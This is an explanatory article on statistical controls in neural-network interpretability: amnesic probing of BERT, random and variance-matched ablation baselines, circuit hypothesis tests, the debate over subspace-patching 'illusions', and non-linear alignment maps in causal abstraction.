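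Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so part of the variation came from the search itself. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in both connections and behaviour. Before concluding that a model uses different mechanisms for two prompts, a researcher should therefore test each circuit on the other prompt.

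## Does an intervention beat a random direction, circuit or network?

Almost any disturbance can change a network's output, so a researcher who claims that a particular direction or circuit matters needs to compare it with random ones of similar size. Deciding what counts as similar is hard, and an explanation can beat every random control and still be wrong or incomplete.

### Removing a property or removing random directions

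Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's final vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
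4. Let BERT predict words from the altered vectors and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions instead.

Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. Coarse parts of speech have 12 labels and took 22 rounds, so the team removed 264 of the 768 directions. The table shows word prediction accuracy in per cent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so accuracy starts at 94%.

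| Property | Directions removed | Before | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

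The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where removing the property did far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries can be decoded but are apparently not used. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information from the final layer did no harm.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but the control gives this little support. Removing the labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, because either way only about 30 directions remained. When the team hid the word to be predicted, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the vectors have. Accuracy fell to 4.67% with both the real and the random directions, so that comparison provides no evidence about dependency labels.

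When the word was hidden, part-of-speech information mattered most for small, closed groups of words such as conjunctions. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 73%. On nouns, removing the tags lowered accuracy from 43% to 34%, and removing random directions caused a drop nearly half as large.

The removed directions may also carry information that merely correlates with the property. To test for this, the team gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also destroyed other information. Full recovery is limited evidence that nothing else was lost, because the correct labels can help even an undamaged model. When the word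 was hidden, restoring the coarse tags raised accuracy to 66%, well above the original 57%.

### When a random direction is too weak

Many studies remove a single direction, but a single random direction is a poor comparison because it usually overlaps very little with any given direction. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/d. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, this is about 0.02%.

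A random direction will therefore hardly touch the property, as a control should. But it also leaves nearly everything else in place. If h is an activation and v a direction of length 1, removing v takes away a variance of Var(h · v), which for a random v averages

total variance / d

Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If a probe's direction carries 5% of the total variance in 4,096 dimensions, removing it takes away about 205 times as much variance as removing a random direction does on average. Any damage could therefore be due to the amount of variance removed rather than to what the direction encodes.

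A fairer control matches the size of the intervention. When a researcher adds a vector to the activations, a random vector of the same norm, or length, moves them equally far. Ablation needs more care, because setting the projection onto v to zero moves an activation by a squared distance that averages

Var(h · v) + (average of h · v)²

Suppose the projections onto two directions both have a variance of 9, but average 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Setting either projection to zero removes the same amount of variation, but it moves activations by an average squared distance of 9 for the first direction and 109 for the second. The second ablation may push activations far outside the range that later layers received in training. Replacing each projection with its direction's average instead of zero avoids this problem, so the researcher only has to match the directions on variance.

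Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe's direction. In four combinations of task and small network, removing these directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.0034% on average, while removing the probe's direction lowered it by 19% to 69%. But the variance match may have been poor. Most of the probe directions carried tens of times the variance of a random one, and 10,000 random draws would almost never produce such a direction. Jiang aimed for a match within 20% but accepted looser ones when too few candidates qualified.

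It is more reliable to construct the match. Take two perpendicular directions, a and b, along which the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 20 and 0.5. The mixture v = cos θ × a + sin θ × b has a variance of

20 cos²θ + 0.5 sin²θ

This equals 10 when cos²θ is about 0.49. Repeating this with other pairs gives a set of matched controls. They are stricter than ordinary random directions because high-variance directions are more likely to carry something the network uses.

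Removing a probe's direction can also be an uninformative test if the direction carries too little variance. Many researchers rescale every activation to the same spread before training a probe. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale then gives extra weight to activations that barely vary. In one language model that Jiang tested, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which is weak evidence about whether the model used the property.

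### Removing one direction does not remove the property

Researchers often take a large drop after an ablation as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the property. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

The networks had four layers, each 128 numbers wide, and spanned five architectures, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text. Each network learned one of three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even (parity), combining a series of permutations, or tracking how deeply brackets were nested. The new probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

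Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as the activation (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Ablating that number gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The ablation tests whether later layers depend on the first copy. If they do, the output gets worse even though the answer is still available. If they use the second copy instead, the output doesn't change even though the network needs the answer.

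Jiang therefore removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and compared the damage with that from equally many random directions. The damage is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that was lost:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and permutations, the relative drop was 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten task-architecture combinations, compared with at most 0.04 for random directions. Removing only the probe's direction had caused a drop of 0 to 4.9% according to the main text, but the appendix reports drops of 19% and 32% for parity in two of the same architectures.

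On nested brackets, the procedure removed 100 of the 128 directions, and removing 100 random directions lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison is more informative after 32 directions, when removing the probe directions had lowered the transformer's score by 0.83 and removing random ones had lowered it by 0.04.

These results are good evidence that the networks rely on the directions the probes found. They are weaker evidence that the networks need the property, because in many cases it remained after the removal. In LSTMs trained on parity, the relative drop was 0.97, yet a new probe still scored 86% against a chance level of 50%, so the later layers evidently failed while much of the answer was still readable. The random subspaces matched the real ones only in the number of directions, so part of the difference could come from how much variance was removed.

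In one Mamba network, by contrast, removing 23 directions brought the probe close to chance but left performance on parity unchanged. The network may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, so even a complete linear erasure can't show that a network works without the property.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six proposed circuits, each a set of connections between a network's components. Two came from transformers that people had built by compiling a program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models:

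- The circuit for "John and Mary" sentences, in GPT-2 small.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, for the prompts about the year a war ended.
- The induction circuit, in a small transformer, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit, in another small transformer, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

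To run a circuit alone, the team replaced the activations passing through all other connections with activations from a corrupted prompt. To remove a circuit, they replaced the activations passing through the circuit's own connections instead. They created random circuits by following random paths from the network's input to its output until they had enough connections.

| Test | A circuit passes if | Trained models' circuits that passed |
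|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It outscores the full network on roughly half the prompts (40% to 60%) | None |
| Independence | Once it is gone, the remaining network's scores have no detectable connection with the full network's | Induction |
| Minimality | None of its connections appears as unimportant as a randomly added one | Induction, docstring |
| Sufficiency | It imitates the full network better than at least 90% of random circuits | All four, against random circuits up to a certain size |
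| Partial necessity | Removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size | All four against circuits from the rest of the network; all but docstring against circuits from the whole network |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. (The paper's caption for these results says that a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, but the text treats a tick as a pass.)

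The null hypothesis in the first three tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass because there was too little data to find a flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass.

The other two tests require positive evidence. A proposed circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits imitated the network better than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%.

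A proposed circuit can beat random circuits that contain 90% of the network and still include many connections it doesn't need, because the random circuits nearly always lack an essential connection. If a behaviour needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit keeps each connection with a probability of 0.9, it will keep all 50 with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of those in the "John and Mary" circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour.

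The damage from removing a circuit was harder to interpret. In both GPT-2 tasks, replacing activations throughout the network did less damage than replacing only those in the proposed circuit. This result probably came from mixing activations from two prompts, because it did not occur when the team set activations to zero instead.

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching, which gives it a further advantage over random circuits. Running the same search on networks with random weights would control for this.

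### Waking a dormant pathway

Some methods search for a single direction to patch. If A and B are the activations from two prompts, patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 gives

patched activation = B + (v · A − v · B) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second is the same for both prompts, but changing it would change the output. For simplicity, let the output equal the second number, and let v be the diagonal (1, 1)/√2.

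| Run | First number | Second number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B with A's whole activation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B patched along the diagonal | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying only its component along the diagonal does. This adds half of the difference between the prompts' first numbers to the second number. Makelov and colleagues call the second number's direction dormant because it doesn't normally vary with the information being studied.

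A comparison with random directions would not reveal this, because a search that selects directions for their effect on the output can find the diagonal, which will then beat nearly all random directions.

A transformer's feed-forward layers can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, they expand each vector to 3,072 numbers and then compress it to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of these layers that seemed to encode which position held the answer in "John and Mary" sentences, even though earlier research had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They also found similar directions for factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

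They still accept subspace patching in some cases. They also found a direction in the main stream of vectors between layers that does seem to encode the answer's position. They supported this with further tests of how the model uses the direction, and they consider patches in that stream less prone to the problem.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed one of the search methods, accept the algebra but dispute this interpretation and the word "illusion". Real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores. A direction that faithfully represents a piece of information may therefore include an ignored part, so the presence of that part doesn't make the direction misleading.

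Their main example is the toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues consider that the third number truly carries the information and that a mixture of the first two is illusory. Their test keeps only the part of a direction that later layers can read and repeats the patch. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect.

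Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5. Patching the third number changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the readable part changes it to 1.8. The direction that both sides consider genuine therefore fails the test. The same calculation for the illusory mixture gives 2.6, so the test wrongly ranks the illusory direction above the genuine one.

Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the readable part to length 1. The output is then 5 for both directions, so the test rules out neither, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the loss larger. Their conclusion that the test can't identify the genuine direction here still holds. But a network with a single output number is an unusually hard case, because later layers can read only one direction.

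Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in the feed-forward layers produced the answer expected under the proposed account in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the original problems. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the names. If a patch lowers the difference from 3 to 1, it removes two thirds of the model's preference without changing its answer. Wu and colleagues consider such a patch a failure to find anything.

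The two teams partly disagree about what a patch is meant to show. A successful patch is enough to show that a direction can steer the output. To test whether the network uses the direction in ordinary runs, it also helps to patch the whole component. If that has no effect, the component may be inactive, or two routes through it may cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to occur in every feed-forward layer between two communicating components.

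### A perfect score on a random network

Wu and colleagues prefer interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), a percentage used to test an account of the steps a network takes to reach its answer. This approach is called causal abstraction because the account leaves out most of the network's detail but should still predict the effects of interventions.

Suppose the account says that a network adds three numbers by first calculating S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher tests it as follows:

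1. Run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6.
2. Replace the part of the base activation that is supposed to hold S with the corresponding part of the source activation.
3. Check whether the network now answers 12, which is the source's S (9) plus the base's c (3).
4. Repeat with many pairs. IIA is the share for which the network gives the predicted answer.

To find the part of an activation that holds S, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation into separate slots. They swap the value in the slot for S, then run the map in reverse to turn the slots back into an activation. Most studies allow only linear maps, which find S if it lies along fixed directions.

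Causal abstraction doesn't require the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under certain assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. They also used non-linear maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on indirect object identification, a task these models can't solve.

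The addition example shows how a map can do the addition itself. A random network doesn't add, but it gives each input its own activation. The map can learn to recognise 1 + 2 + 3, write 3 in the slot for S and store the identity of the whole input in another slot. After the swap, the slots contain 9 and "1 + 2 + 3". No real input produces this combination, so the map can turn it into any activation that makes the network output 12.

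This is a strong reason to restrict the map, and it resembles the case against large probes. A linear map is far less able to do the task's calculations itself. But a network may store information in a nonlinear form, and a linear map would then miss a correct account. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because researchers can't determine from IIA alone how complex a map to allow.

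Running the same kind of map on random networks shows how much of the score the map can produce when the network is untrained. Testing the map on unseen inputs, such as new names, would also help detect memorisation. Neither check would establish that the explanation is the only one that fits, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that an incompatible explanation may also have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

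### Two sufficient circuits

The same paper gives a small example of how two circuits can both be right. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B

Y is 1 if at least one of the components is 1, so the network always outputs X. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. The last two columns of the table show another test, which sets one component to 1 while X is 0. A component outside the circuit stays at 0 here too.

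| System | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, a circuit with only component A, only component B, or both reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, but leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

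If two attention heads were each enough to produce a behaviour, removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. The same pattern can appear in real language models because other components sometimes compensate for the one removed.

Random controls don't resolve this either. Suppose the network has 98 other components that do nothing. A circuit containing only A beats 98% of random one-component circuits, and so does a circuit containing only B. Both would pass a test like the one for sufficiency, so a researcher who found either could report a significant result without knowing that the other existed.

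The last two columns of the table do separate the circuits. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit with both. These interventions are called interchange interventions because they give a component the value it would have on another input. They work here because the researcher already knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, the backup pathway may become active only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is still an open problem.
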